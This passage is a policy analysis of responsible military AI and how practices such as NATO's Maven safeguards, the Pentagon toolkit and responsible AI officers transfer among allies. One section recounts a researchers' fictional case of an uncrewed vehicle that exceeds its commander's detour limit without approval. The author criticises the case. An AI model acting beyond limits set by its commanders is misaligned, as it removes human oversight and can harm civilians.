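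The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which carries less weight than a department instruction. This difference has mattered more since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" for AI. According to the War Department, the team can waive requirements not set by statute, which presumably include the tenets. The department also says it now treats obstacles in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Hegseth had already cut the office that independently tests weapons from 94 staff to 45, according to t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*.

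The AI office still promises "secure and responsible" systems, and its responsible AI bodies still exist, but they lack people and a clear mandate. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department as a whole had no shortage of senior people in charge, but often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

### Human command instead of human control

Some researchers think the usual standard, meaningful human control, poorly describes the commander's job. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, define control as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. They argue that requiring such oversight wastes the advantages of autonomous machines, slows decisions and fails when the enemy jams the link. They prefer to extend mission command, in which a commander sets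 the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Under their model, the unit as a whole provides accountability through its training, doctrine and chain of command. Devitt's earlier version of the idea relied on written directives to set limits in advance.

In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. The researchers see this as good mission command, comparable to what one would expect from a human subordinate.

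The example also illustrates the main objection, that "command" loosens the requirement for human judgement. The vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and approval came only after it had left the route. That is probably acceptable for a short detour to save a life. If the limit had been a minimum distance between a target and a village, approval afterwards would not have protected the villagers.

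The comparison with a human subordinate is also weak. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why, and a court can punish the lieutenant if the reason is bad. Of the six principles of mission command they examine, the researchers consider only the acceptance of risk fully applicable to machines, and they accept that mutual trust does not apply at all. Making the whole unit accountable may also mean that no particular person is held accountable.

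Supporters of human control do not always demand constant supervision, though. Under British policy, people can exercise meaningful human control through design, testing and limits set beforehand. The two ideas therefore overlap a good deal, and the important difference is what a machine may do when it reaches a limit and cannot contact anyone. A commander could let it relax limits on time or route but never those that protect civilians, and could require it to stop or withdraw if it cannot comply.

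AI decision-support systems raise a milder version of the problem, since a person acts on each output. But a commander who tells software to "find the guns that threaten the crossing" also lets it interpret the commander's intention, so somebody still has to check which guns it left out.

### An officer who cannot stop a deployment

Neither the British directive nor CSET's proposal clearly gives the responsible officer power to switch a system off, but the officer can still warn the commander in writing. A commander who has read a warning about the nine lorries has to act on it or be ready to explain why not, and the warning may matter in a later inquiry. For this to work, the officer needs direct access to the commander and a written reply, with a copy kept outside the unit. Otherwise, an officer whose promotion depends on the commander may delay the warning.

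A limited power to suspend would strengthen the post. In the corps, the officer could stop the detector from contributing to target nominations for an hour, after which the commander would have to restore it personally or leave it off. The commander would keep the final say, but continuing to use the detector after a warning would require a decision. The rule would need an exception for troops under fire, because a mistaken suspension could cost lives. It would also create a risk that a commander might take the officer's silence as proof that the system was safe.

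British senior officers already have something close to a veto if they can refuse to accept the risk when a system is handed over. The ministry could show whether they use it by publishing how many objections they raise each year, how many lead to changes and how many their superiors overrule. A year without objections might mean the systems were good, but Parliament would have reason to ask what the officers had examined.

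## How practices pass from one allied military to another

In October 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence endorsed the plan for responsible AI officers inside British units, keeping CSET's list of duties but adapting the role to its own structure. It extended the role beyond military units to its other organisations, gave the AI officers a route to its existing senior officers, and planned to connect the AI officers through communities of interest, for example under its Defence AI Centre.

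Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the practice has spread. The ministry wrote that CSET had "also" recommended the approach, so British staff may have had the idea already. The ministry did not say how many units have such an officer.

Transfer can stall at several points. An army can read an ally's checklist without ordering anyone to use it. If it does give the order, busy staff may ignore the order or fill in the form without changing how they work. Good evidence of adoption would include both the order and something staff produce by following it, such as completed assessments, examination results or incident counts. Allies publish very little of this evidence.

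### NATO's review board and its certification standard

The most formal route is NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers agreed to establish in October 2022. Each member state nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes toolkits, guides the use of AI in NATO's own commands and agencies, and gives allies a place to compare practices.

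The mandate that NATO published for the board requires people who lead AI projects in NATO's commands and agencies to assess periodically how well they follow the six principles of responsible use. The lead of a project like the corps's howitzer detector would have to explain, for instance, how investigators could trace a wrong mark. The assessment makes someone consider the question, but the people doing it usually want their project to continue, and NATO does not appear to publish the results.

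Member states can choose whether to use the board's toolkits. If the corps on the river belonged to a NATO headquarters and had brigades from three countries, the headquarters would have to assess its own AI projects, but each brigade would do so only if its government required it. Under its mandate, the board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That is reasonable, because the board could easily produce too many forms, but a project lead could also cite the instruction to resist almost any demanding check.

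The board's main product was supposed to be a certification standard for responsible AI. The board began work in February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that the standard was due by the end of that year. The standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances" and help companies as well as military organisations. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it, while member states could choose whether to.

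NATO has started work on an AI standard but has probably not issued it. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed standards and assessment templates among the outcomes NATO wanted, and treated a baseline for testing and certification as something to develop. The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, includes the start of work on the standard but not its completion, even though it includes events as small as the launch of a pilot product catalogue. An internal version could exist, but it would not help companies and national forces that cannot read it.

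NATO planned the standard as a process standard, so even a finished version would cover only how a team works, for example whether it defined the task, tested the system and kept the results. Two detectors could both earn a certificate even if one wrongly flagged 2 percent of the objects it should ignore and the other flagged 10 percent. An ally that saw the certificate would know the detector had been tested, but would still need to ask for its error rates.

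NATO has also started to arrange product tests. The first testing campaign at its range for uncrewed systems in Latvia took place in March 2026. NATO's plan for faster adoption includes "standards of approval" for new technology and aims to bring new products into service within 24 months. The tests could give allies shared evidence if NATO extends them to AI decision-support systems and includes the staff who will use them.

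### The Pentagon's toolkit and the NATO version

The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, which the Pentagon published online in November 2023, is the most detailed set of materials that an ally can copy. It combines an assessment with a list of software tools, and the assessment has six steps. For the howitzer detector they might go like this:

1. The team writes down its concerns, such as the risk that the detector will mark farm lorries.
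2. It chooses a way to measure each concern, here the share of lorries that the detector marks.
3. It tries to fix the problem, perhaps by training the model on more pictures of lorries.
4. It measures again.
5. It files the results where other projects can find them.
6. It watches for a decline once the detector is in use.

The team should settle certain questions before moving to the next stage. A matrix shows what each person contributes to each item, so a programme manager and a tester see different lists. Some of the software tools estimate whether an image differs too much from the training images for the model's output to be reliable.

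CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a presentation from a Pentagon information centre, lists documents used in responsible AI work. They include data cards, which describe where the data came from, as well as model cards, impact assessments and lists of common failures. An allied defence ministry could start using blank versions within days. The gates, which a project must pass to continue, would take longer to adopt because the toolkit leaves many of the pass thresholds to each project. Norway and the United States could both test how many lorries a detector marks, but the acceptable number depends on what each force will do with the marks.

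The toolkit is optional, even for its makers in the United States. A team can use the documents in formal reviews, but the toolkit has no legal or policy authority, so it has little force when an ally receives it.

In October 2024 Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's responsible AI team, told a conference that the team had developed a version of its responsible AI guide with NATO. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, the two sides matched it to NATO's principles and to NATO's approach to data and the life cycle of systems. Matching the principles was probably easy, since NATO's wording on reliability is very close to the Pentagon's. The NATO version is not public, and neither NATO nor the Pentagon has reported how many projects have used it.

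Johnson hoped for reciprocity, meaning that if one country certified a model through a process that matched another's, the second country might not need to repeat the work. This could save months on facts that stay the same when a model moves between countries, such as the origin of its training data. Relying on another country's certificate would be dangerous for error rates, which can change with the conditions of use. A certificate based on snow-free images would be accurate for the corps but misleading for an ally using the same detector in Norway in January. Reciprocity is therefore safest when the certificate states the conditions of each test, so that the second country can see which tests to repeat.

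Allies' copies of a toolkit can also come to differ over time. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) now offers an AI Assurance Toolkit, which appears to be the successor to the original. CDAO describes it as a way for teams to evaluate their own projects against the department's ethical principles, and promises to keep updating it. The division behind the original was short of staff in early 2026, so it may have had little time to help NATO keep up. Two allies could therefore both use "the American toolkit" but work from different questions.

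### What came with NATO's Maven

Practices built into shared software reach users more directly than those written in a checklist. If the software shows an image's age beside the confidence value, every user sees it, whether or not their government has endorsed the practice. NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 is the largest test so far of whether responsible practices transfer with the software.

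SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Mons, says the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, gives the same date and attributes it to a SHAPE press release of 30 June. But Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) mentions only an initial operating capability earlier in the year. SHAPE is the more direct source. Its announcement means that the system met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. A separate board also approved the system for NATO's classified network. Neither decision establishes whether staff know how often Maven is wrong.

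Forces News reports that all 32 NATO member states have access to Maven and that everyone in Allied Command Operations can use it, with the rest of NATO expected to follow. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, puts the number of users above 10,000. This is much stronger evidence of adoption than any toolkit can offer, but it is evidence that allies have adopted the software, not that they have adopted practices for using it responsibly.

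One protective practice clearly did come with the software. Countries often set conditions on the intelligence they lend to NATO, and NATO used to rely on people to remember them. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that he can now tag an image as "not for targeting", and the software will keep it out of the targeting workflow. If one of the corps's allies supplied a commercial satellite image on that condition, an analyst preparing a target nomination would never see it and so could not use it by mistake.

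Allied militaries can share a practice for labelling data through two NATO technical standards, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. The first sets out how to write a label, and the second how to attach it to data so that the label stays with the data when it is shared. Rozouvan reports, citing David's social media posts, that NATO's Maven system complies with both. Any member state can use the same labels in its own systems.

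The tag can be lost when someone copies information by hand, as the drone crew did in the farm lorry case. If an analyst types what a restricted image shows into a new report, that report may carry no tag, and the restriction would fail even though the software had worked correctly. NATO could check for this by planting restricted images in an exercise and searching the target list for anything derived from them.

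The evidence for other practices is weaker:

| Practice | What came with the software | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses at the Joint Warfare Centre, with help from Palantir | Whether staff learn error rates or practise rejecting wrong outputs |
| Displays | A common map, and more than 50 applications that NATO deployed during 2025 | Whether anyone has tested how well allied staff read them |
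| Decision records | General claims of built-in transparency and accountability | What the system stores about each decision, for how long, and which countries may read it |
| Control of updates | NATO decides when to install new versions | Whether it tests each version with users first |

Control of updates is valuable because it lets NATO refuse to install a new version until testers have finished with it. The pace makes this difficult. Fifty applications in a year is about one a week, and the task force that oversees them had eight people, though David expects it to double. The task force reaches milestones within days or weeks, whereas Lubecke says that earlier work to connect allied networks, which grew out of the war in Afghanistan, has made slow progress for a decade. The applications that affect the use of force would need testers from outside the task force.

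Attitudes and claims pass between allies along with software. Lubecke, describing how machines should pass data to one another, said that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. He was talking about speed of communication, and machines can exchange coordinates without help. But a headquarters that applied this view to target nominations would undo most of the checks described earlier.

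The best-known American figure, the comparison of 20 people with about 2,000, has also reached Europe. It appears in 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Times. Staff who hear the comparison at the start of a NATO course also need to be told that it does not include a count of wrong targets.

David told Forces News that generals and admirals understand the need for the software, and that the resistance comes from a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather keep using PowerPoint. He is probably right about many of them, but middle-ranking officers also decide how long a check takes and notice when two reports rest on the same image. To his superiors, an officer who avoids Maven because nobody will tell him its false-alarm rate looks much like one who dislikes change. NATO could ask these officers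 for their reasons before trying to persuade them to use the software.

### Exercises and exchanges of staff

An exercise can pass on habits that are hard to write down. If a British analyst delays a request from an impatient colonel and the colonel accepts the delay, the Danish analyst at the next desk learns that this is allowed. Nobody has to formally adopt the practice. The visitors take the experience home, and their own force then decides whether to change its courses or orders.

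NATO used Maven in Steadfast Deterrence, an exercise that ended on 13 May 2026 at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway and other sites. According to the centre's commander, the exercise tested how the system automated the scripting of events and the opposing side's responses. These tasks give the people who run an exercise practice with the software, but they are poor evidence of how a targeting staff would handle wrong nominations. In November 2026 David also led a wargame with AI at Oxford Brookes University in England. Forces News calls it the first of its kind for the alliance but reports no results.

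The US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment was closer to real command work, since operators from Canada and the United Kingdom used AI tools to generate courses of action. What happened afterwards matters more for transfer, but the published results cover only the event itself. Adoption would mean, for example, that the Canadians later added planted errors to their own training.

Exercises could produce such evidence at little cost. The organisers could give each national team the same 30 wrong nominations, mixed with correct ones, and count how many it rejects. With only 30, a team that truly catches 70 percent would usually score between 54 and 86 percent, so the organisers could not rank teams of similar skill, but they could identify a team that catches almost none. If they repeated the test a year later, they could see whether teams that had borrowed an ally's course improved more than the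 others. Teams would have to agree in advance who would see the scores, since few armies would volunteer for a public ranking.

### Forums and technical standards

In September 2020, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) started the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for officials from allied and friendly countries. Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles* names 13 countries at the first meeting, including France and the non-NATO members Israel, Japan and South Korea. By May 2021, the forum had 16 countries. That month's meeting covered ways to organise, recruit, educate and train, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021).

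The meeting that dealt most directly with these practices took place in October 2024. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) describes panels and tabletop exercises on putting responsible AI into practice. The members were meeting in person for the first time, and the organisers said the confidential setting led people to speak frankly. Confidentiality helps because officers are unlikely to describe their failures in public, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what any country learned.

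The eleventh meeting, in June 2025, moved on to AI use cases, "from Identification to Impact" (CDAO, 2025). A December 2025 copy of CDAO's news page shows no later meeting. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Its defence partnerships would continue, according to a press release on the trade site Soldier Systems (2026). The partnership therefore still formally exists, but there is no clear sign that it met in 2026.

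The defence information and data chiefs of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) met at the Pentagon in May 2026 and planned to meet again in Sydney in November. The War Department's *Partner Nations Hammer Out Foundation for Digital Transformation at Leadership Summit* reports that they concentrated on Project Arcadia, which is meant to combine information from all five forces into one picture of the battlefield. This makes shared checks more urgent, because if an Australian detector marks a lorry as a howitzer, four other forces may see the mark and take it as fact. The department's account covers data and speed but mentions no common rule for labelling which marks a person has checked.

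AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has gone further and shared the AI itself. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries operated drones and ground vehicles together, retrained models during flight and transferred models between their systems. A country that receives a model gets its weaknesses along with its strengths, and the country's operators may never have seen the model fail. They would also need the model card and the test images. Public accounts do not make clear how much of this work continued in 2026, or whether it extended to software that advises commanders.

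The widest forum is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At the first summit, the Dutch government launched a global commission (GC REAIM), which published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Summits and commissions can agree on what responsible use requires and give officials arguments to use at home. But no force has to adopt the advice, and summit declarations are far removed from analysts' daily work.

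Technical standards cover less ground but are easier to verify. A ministry adopts one by writing it into a contract, and a tester can then check whether the product complies. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* lists standards for this purpose and notes that the European Commission has asked Europe's civilian standards bodies to write more for AI in general. Standards suit questions with a definite right answer, such as how to format a label or what a log entry must contain. For example, a standard could require every target nomination to record when its image was taken, but it could hardly specify whether a three-hour-old image is recent enough to fire on.

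CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* compared allied policies when the United States was still the only country with ethical principles for defence AI. It found broad agreement on obeying existing law, keeping people central, identifying risks during design and reducing them throughout a system's life. Countries differed mainly in how they brought civilian ideas about accountability and trust into defence. CSET saw NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense as the important venues for alignment, and considered the roles of the European Union and the Five Eyes less defined. Five years later, most of the publicly visible activity is in NATO's software and the Five Eyes' data work.

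CSET warned that allies that judge the risks of AI differently may become unwilling to share those risks or to let their forces operate together. For example, a brigade commander might refuse to fire on a target nominated by another country's software. That refusal could be sensible if the commander has never seen the software's error rates, and sharing those rates is a better remedy than telling the commander to trust an ally.

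### What an ally can copy, adapt or must redo

No study has followed a set of practices from one military to another to see which remain in use. The division below is therefore based on analysis of how much each practice depends on the place, people and law of the force that uses it.

| | Practices | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Blank model cards and incident forms, course outlines, label formats, display patterns such as putting an image's age beside its confidence value | They consist of questions, methods or layouts that work in many places |
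| Adapt | Approval levels, limits in rules of engagement, review times, the duties of a responsible AI officer, rules on keeping records | Forces differ in law, ranks and numbers of staff |
| Redo | Error rates and calibration for the new area, tests of the screen with local analysts, operator examinations, rehearsals without the software, the commander's authorisation | The results hold only for certain people, conditions and software versions |

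If an allied brigade takes over a quiet sector upstream and starts using the corps's detector, it can reuse the incident form and the operator course, including the pictures of farm lorries that fooled the software. It can also keep the screen layout, but some of its analysts who work in a second language should try it first, because they may read "probable" or "possible" differently.

The corps has two analysts review every nomination near civilians, but the brigade may have only one analyst on the night shift, so it has to adapt the rule. It could send those nominations to the corps for a second review or stop making them at night. The worst choice would be to drop the second review and keep the rest of the procedure, because nominations would still look to the commander as though they had passed the usual checks. The British ministry's experience suggests that such adaptation is normal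 even within one country. Some of its 17 organisations tailor the central assurance framework to their own work, and they report that using one another's research adds complexity.

A brigade has to recalculate the corps's figures for its own sector. If the quiet sector has only 10 howitzers among 10,000 objects, about one mark in twenty will be correct there, compared with a third on the corps's front. A brigade that copied the corps's figure onto its own model card would expect almost seven times as many correct marks as it would get.

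To check the false-alarm rate, the brigade could run the detector on 1,000 local objects that analysts have identified as something other than a howitzer. Sorting the images by eye takes less than three hours at ten seconds an object. At the old rate of 2 percent, the detector should mark about 20 of them. If it marks 40, something in the new landscape is causing more false alarms. The rate of missed howitzers is harder to check because a sector with ten guns offers too few examples for a test. The brigade would have to borrow the corps's images of howitzers and add what it can from its own area, and its estimate would still be rough.

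Shared software can spread a practice among allies. If NATO built Maven to require a second review of every target nominated near civilians, a brigade would no longer have to write its own rule, and nobody could quietly drop the step at night. But all 32 members would also inherit any mistake in the design, and a small force might not have enough people to do the review. NATO could let countries tighten the check themselves but require a higher headquarters to approve any loosening. Commanders already follow this approach with rules of engagement.

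A force can help its allies adopt its practices by sending more than a certificate or a finished procedure. The brigade needs the corps's test images, the list of known failures, the reasons for each limit and the name of someone to ask, so that it can repeat the tests in days. Otherwise it has to start again or accept the corps's findings unchecked, and in the middle of a campaign it will probably accept them.

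## What stops practices from transferring

An allied brigade that takes over the corps's detector may not receive everything it needs to repeat the tests, because the images are secret or the supplier owns the results. Even if it receives everything, the brigade may have to obey different laws and have nobody free to do the work.

### Secrecy

Secrecy stops allies from sharing incident reports, test data and decision records. The state that produces a piece of intelligence normally decides which allies may read it, and a report that combines several pieces carries the restrictions on all of them. In the farm lorry case, all NATO members might be allowed to see the satellite image, five countries the drone video, and only the corps's own country the drone's location. The full report then couldn't go abroad, although most of it would be harmless to share.

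The corps could write a shorter version for allies, stating that the detector mistakes lorries carrying long pipes for howitzers in daylight images, and how often. An ally's instructors could use this at once to warn their analysts. Its testers would find it less useful, because they need the images to check whether their own version of the detector makes the same mistake. The corps may have to withhold those images, since they could show an enemy how sharp the satellite's pictures are.

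Lin-Greenberg (2020) predicted in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that states would face political barriers to sharing the sensitive data that AI systems need. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, a paper on surveillance and reconnaissance in NATO, still finds allied data scattered across national systems and shared selectively. It proposes a shared cloud in which each ally keeps ownership of its data and controls who receives the results.

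A similar arrangement could work for tests. The brigade would send its detector to the corps, which would run it on the secret images and return only the scores, say 92 of 100 howitzers found and 31 lorries wrongly marked. The brigade would learn how often its detector fails but not what causes the errors. The brigade would also have to trust the corps to choose a fair sample, and its supplier might refuse to let another country's engineers have the model.

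Governments also hold back reports to protect themselves. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) noted that the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement on the Minab school strike after four and a half months. American officials may have told allies more in private. Allies that use Maven have good reason to ask about the strike, because their own target databases could be out of date in the same way.

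Allies could agree in advance to warn one another of software faults within, say, 72 hours, without disclosing the location or casualties. But each country would still decide whether an event in its own forces was a software fault. A government facing a war crimes inquiry may prefer to call the event human error, or to say nothing.

### Law

Differences in law block the transfer of approval procedures and legal reviews more than that of other practices. Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute bind the United Kingdom but not the United States, and most European allies also answer to the European Court of Human Rights. A European force that copies an American procedure may therefore have to add records that its own courts could ask for.

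Allies' legal duties are more alike than the list of treaties suggests. A 2026 article on The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, argues that Australia and its partners share the main legal rules and differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they expect. The shared rules require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

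Legal reviews are harder to share. Australia has committed to reviewing new weapons, means and methods of warfare under Article 36 when it acquires them. According to The Cove, scholars are still debating whether a state must review a decision-support system again when the supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. If one ally reviews every version of the detector and another reviewed only the first, the second ally has no review of version 3.2 to share and may not see why it should do one.

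If allies exchanged their reviews, each could at least reuse the facts in them, such as what the system does and how it was tested. The legal conclusion would be harder to reuse, because it depends on the reviewing state's treaties and how that state meant to use the system. A brigade that uses the detector to nominate targets can't rely on a review that approved it for guiding drones.

### Policy and national caveats

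Even where the law is the same, governments describe the human role in different words. The table draws on The Cove and, for Germany, on Oktenli's *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026).

| Who | Wording or position | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons |
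| United Kingdom | "Meaningful human control", through human involvement that suits the context | Ministry of Defence policy on AI |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Principles of Responsible Use |
| Germany | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control, and wants an international ban | Coalition agreement of 2021 |

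Oktenli treats Germany and the United States as proof that allies diverge. US guidance describes the American standard as deliberately flexible, and the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which NATO expert bodies have used. The example is weaker for AI decision-support systems because both countries' positions concern autonomous weapons, and neither text specifies how long an officer should spend on a target nomination. Germany's position also comes from a 2021 agreement signed by a government that has since left office.

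The wording could still block a common rule. If NATO proposed a minimum review time for every target nominated near civilians, one ally might welcome the rule as a form of human control, while another might object that it limits commanders' judgement. Officials could avoid the dispute by agreeing on a 60-second minimum without agreeing on the principle behind it. That would work until somebody wanted an exception, which the two allies would judge on different grounds.

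US changes since 2025 may have widened the gap. The Pentagon has let its responsible AI offices shrink and set up a team that can waive some requirements. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), adds that the Pentagon cut its offices for protecting civilians and promoted "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". The paper says this decision is difficult to separate from the civilian toll of the Iran war. An ally that wants to learn from American work on civilian harm may now find fewer people to ask.

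The effect of these changes is clearer in staffing and priorities than in the written standard. Oktenli was still citing Directive 3000.09 as US policy in August 2026. The same divide exists within European forces. Several British practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, since the enemy ignores them. The team behind the Digital Targeting Web, a British programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, listed "automation by default, human by exception" among its principles. A British officer who shares that view may agree more with an American counterpart than with a British lawyer.

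National caveats, the restrictions a state places on what its forces may do in a coalition operation, prevent allies from using a single approval procedure for all targets. Tollast and colleagues recall that during the Kosovo war in 1999, allies argued at length over whether to strike Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. An ally that refuses to bomb bridges can't simply adopt a procedure that lets a corps commander approve such strikes.

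Software can enforce the simpler caveats, as NATO's version of Maven already does with images tagged "not for targeting". Summers suggests also using AI to flag coalition sensitivities to the commander, but his own example shows how difficult this could be. In it, a strike on an enemy commander would be lawful, but the enemy commander is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance and is in secret talks about a ceasefire. The software could flag the site, but it could flag the talks only if someone had entered them in a system that all the allies can read, which would be unwise for the government running the talks.

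### Small forces

Some allies have too few people to test software, train operators or review target nominations twice. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, judges that the alliance as a whole cannot yet attack hundreds of targets a day. It proposes using AI to increase capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeting staff. If nominations rise tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, a three-minute review shrinks to 18 seconds. Small forces would find this hardest because they have no reserve of reviewers.

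Testing an application takes about as much work in a small force as in a large one. Suppose it takes two people a week to test one application. At NATO's 2025 pace of about 50 new applications a year, testing them all would occupy two people full-time. A large army could easily spare them, but a small one might have only two people with the right skills, and they may already be running the network.

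Several small allies could share a test team. It would probably do better work than a pair of part-time testers in each country, and it could keep one collection of difficult images for all of them. But updates arrive everywhere on the same day, so if the team spends three working days with each of five countries, the last one waits three weeks for its result. Each country also has to release its own scarce analysts for the test.

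Lin-Greenberg expected allies without any AI to struggle to work alongside partners that have it. These allies will still receive nominations from those partners, and will have to judge them without having used the software that produced them. A partner could lend them a trained analyst who knows the detector's usual mistakes, but that analyst would answer to another government.

### Language, habits and borrowed test results

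Differences in analysts, as well as in landscape, make test results less transferable. Suppose the detector produces 200 wrong nominations in a month and the corps's analysts reject 80 percent of them, so 40 get through. If the brigade's analysts reject only 60 percent, 80 get through, even though the software is identical.

The brigade's analysts may recognise howitzers as well as the corps's do, but they may have less practice with the software or serve in a force where lieutenants are expected not to keep colonels waiting. The AutoPractices exercises, in which a trainee has to contradict the system, rest on the assumption that contradicting a superior is at least possible. An army where this is not possible would first have to change how its officers treat subordinates, which a borrowed course won't do in a week.

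Allies can use the same word differently without noticing. In one force, a "confirmed" target may be one that a second analyst has looked at, while in another it may be one that a different sensor has also found. If the first force reports a "confirmed" howitzer to the second, the second force's gunners will believe that two sensors found it when only one did. *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 article in The National Interest, warned about coalition members having different treaties, rules of engagement and cultural norms, and recommended a common technical glossary. A glossary would help if staff consulted it, but under pressure they will probably use "confirmed" as they always have. It would be safer for the software to show "2 analysts, 1 sensor" instead.

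The National Interest also called for developers to stress-test AI systems in conditions that resemble a coalition. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls more broadly for an assessment of whether decision-support systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where forces use them. An ally's test can meet this standard only for the ally's own conditions, but the brigade can still use it to decide which failures to look for first.

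### Suppliers

Testing an explanation, rerunning a past decision and checking an update all require access to the model. A supplier that treats its model as a trade secret can block all three, and the ally then has to accept the supplier's assurances.

A buyer with no other supplier is in a poor position to demand access. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that NATO bought Maven in about six months without a competition. A representative of NATO's military headquarters said that the software was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. This suggested that it would run, but did not give the other members error rates for their own use. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told Politico that there was "no real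 competitor" able to deliver quickly enough.

*Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, in the newsletter The Wald Brief, reports that NATO's purchase of Maven from Palantir angered the French in particular. It describes the French government as unwilling to hand combat data to an American company or to depend on an unpredictable partner. A German official ruled out adopting Palantir for the armed forces' own needs (Harici, *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns*), although they use intelligence that NATO's Maven produces. Germany may therefore act on outputs from a system that it doesn't control and whose operators it hasn't trained.

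The proposed remedy is a European supplier. France has developed Arcadia, an AI command-and-control system, and was due to begin testing it in a NATO exercise in June 2026, according to Rommen (2026) of Euronews. In a joint declaration in July (German government, 2026), France and Germany agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" that would take account of Arcadia and comparable German systems.

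In internal government notes, German officials warned that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali of Politico reported on 3 September. TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* summarises their account, but TNW has not seen the notes. All the data and technology behind Arcadia reportedly come from French defence companies, among them Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus. According to the notes, the European Commission refused to treat Arcadia as a defence project of common interest, though France may apply again.

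A second system would also reduce the benefits allies get from sharing software. If the French use Arcadia, the Germans build their own platform and other allies stay with Maven, a better warning added to one system will reach only the analysts who use it. The three systems could still exchange data if they used the same labels, and the French armed forces minister has promised that Arcadia will meet NATO standards. But each system would need its own tests, courses and list of known failures. Competition might at least make all three suppliers more willing to open their models to testers.

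A supplier's home government can also disrupt a system. In February 2026, the US government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disputed the conditions under which the government could use the company's models. The Cove's brief chronology begins with an executive order on 27 February that ended Anthropic's federal contract. A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for an emergency stay.

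The war with Iran began the day after the order, but Summers and several news reports describe Maven as running Claude during the war. If they and The Cove are right, removing a model from a working targeting system takes much longer than ordering its removal.

The same thing could happen to an ally that had no part in the dispute. Suppose the brigade has tested a system built on one language model, examined its operators on it and completed a legal review. If a foreign government then forces the supplier to change the model, the brigade must repeat all three steps or stop using the system. The Cove cites the dispute as a reason to require a new legal review whenever the model changes.

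Such a dispute could also change what the system is allowed to do. Some allies might rely on a company's conditions of use as an extra safeguard, but those conditions can be dropped in a negotiation that the allies don't attend. Allies would be safer writing the limits they want into their own orders. They could also ask for contracts that require notice of any change and let them keep the old version while they test the new one. But a contract with an American company does not bind the American government, so it may not help in a dispute like this.

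### One target, three allies

Suppose three allies are defending the river together. Ally A flies a drone, Ally B runs the detector, and Ally C has an aircraft nearby. NATO is planning something similar on a larger scale. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes a network of sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres of the border with Russia and Belarus. The network would use data from several members, and humans would decide on strikes.

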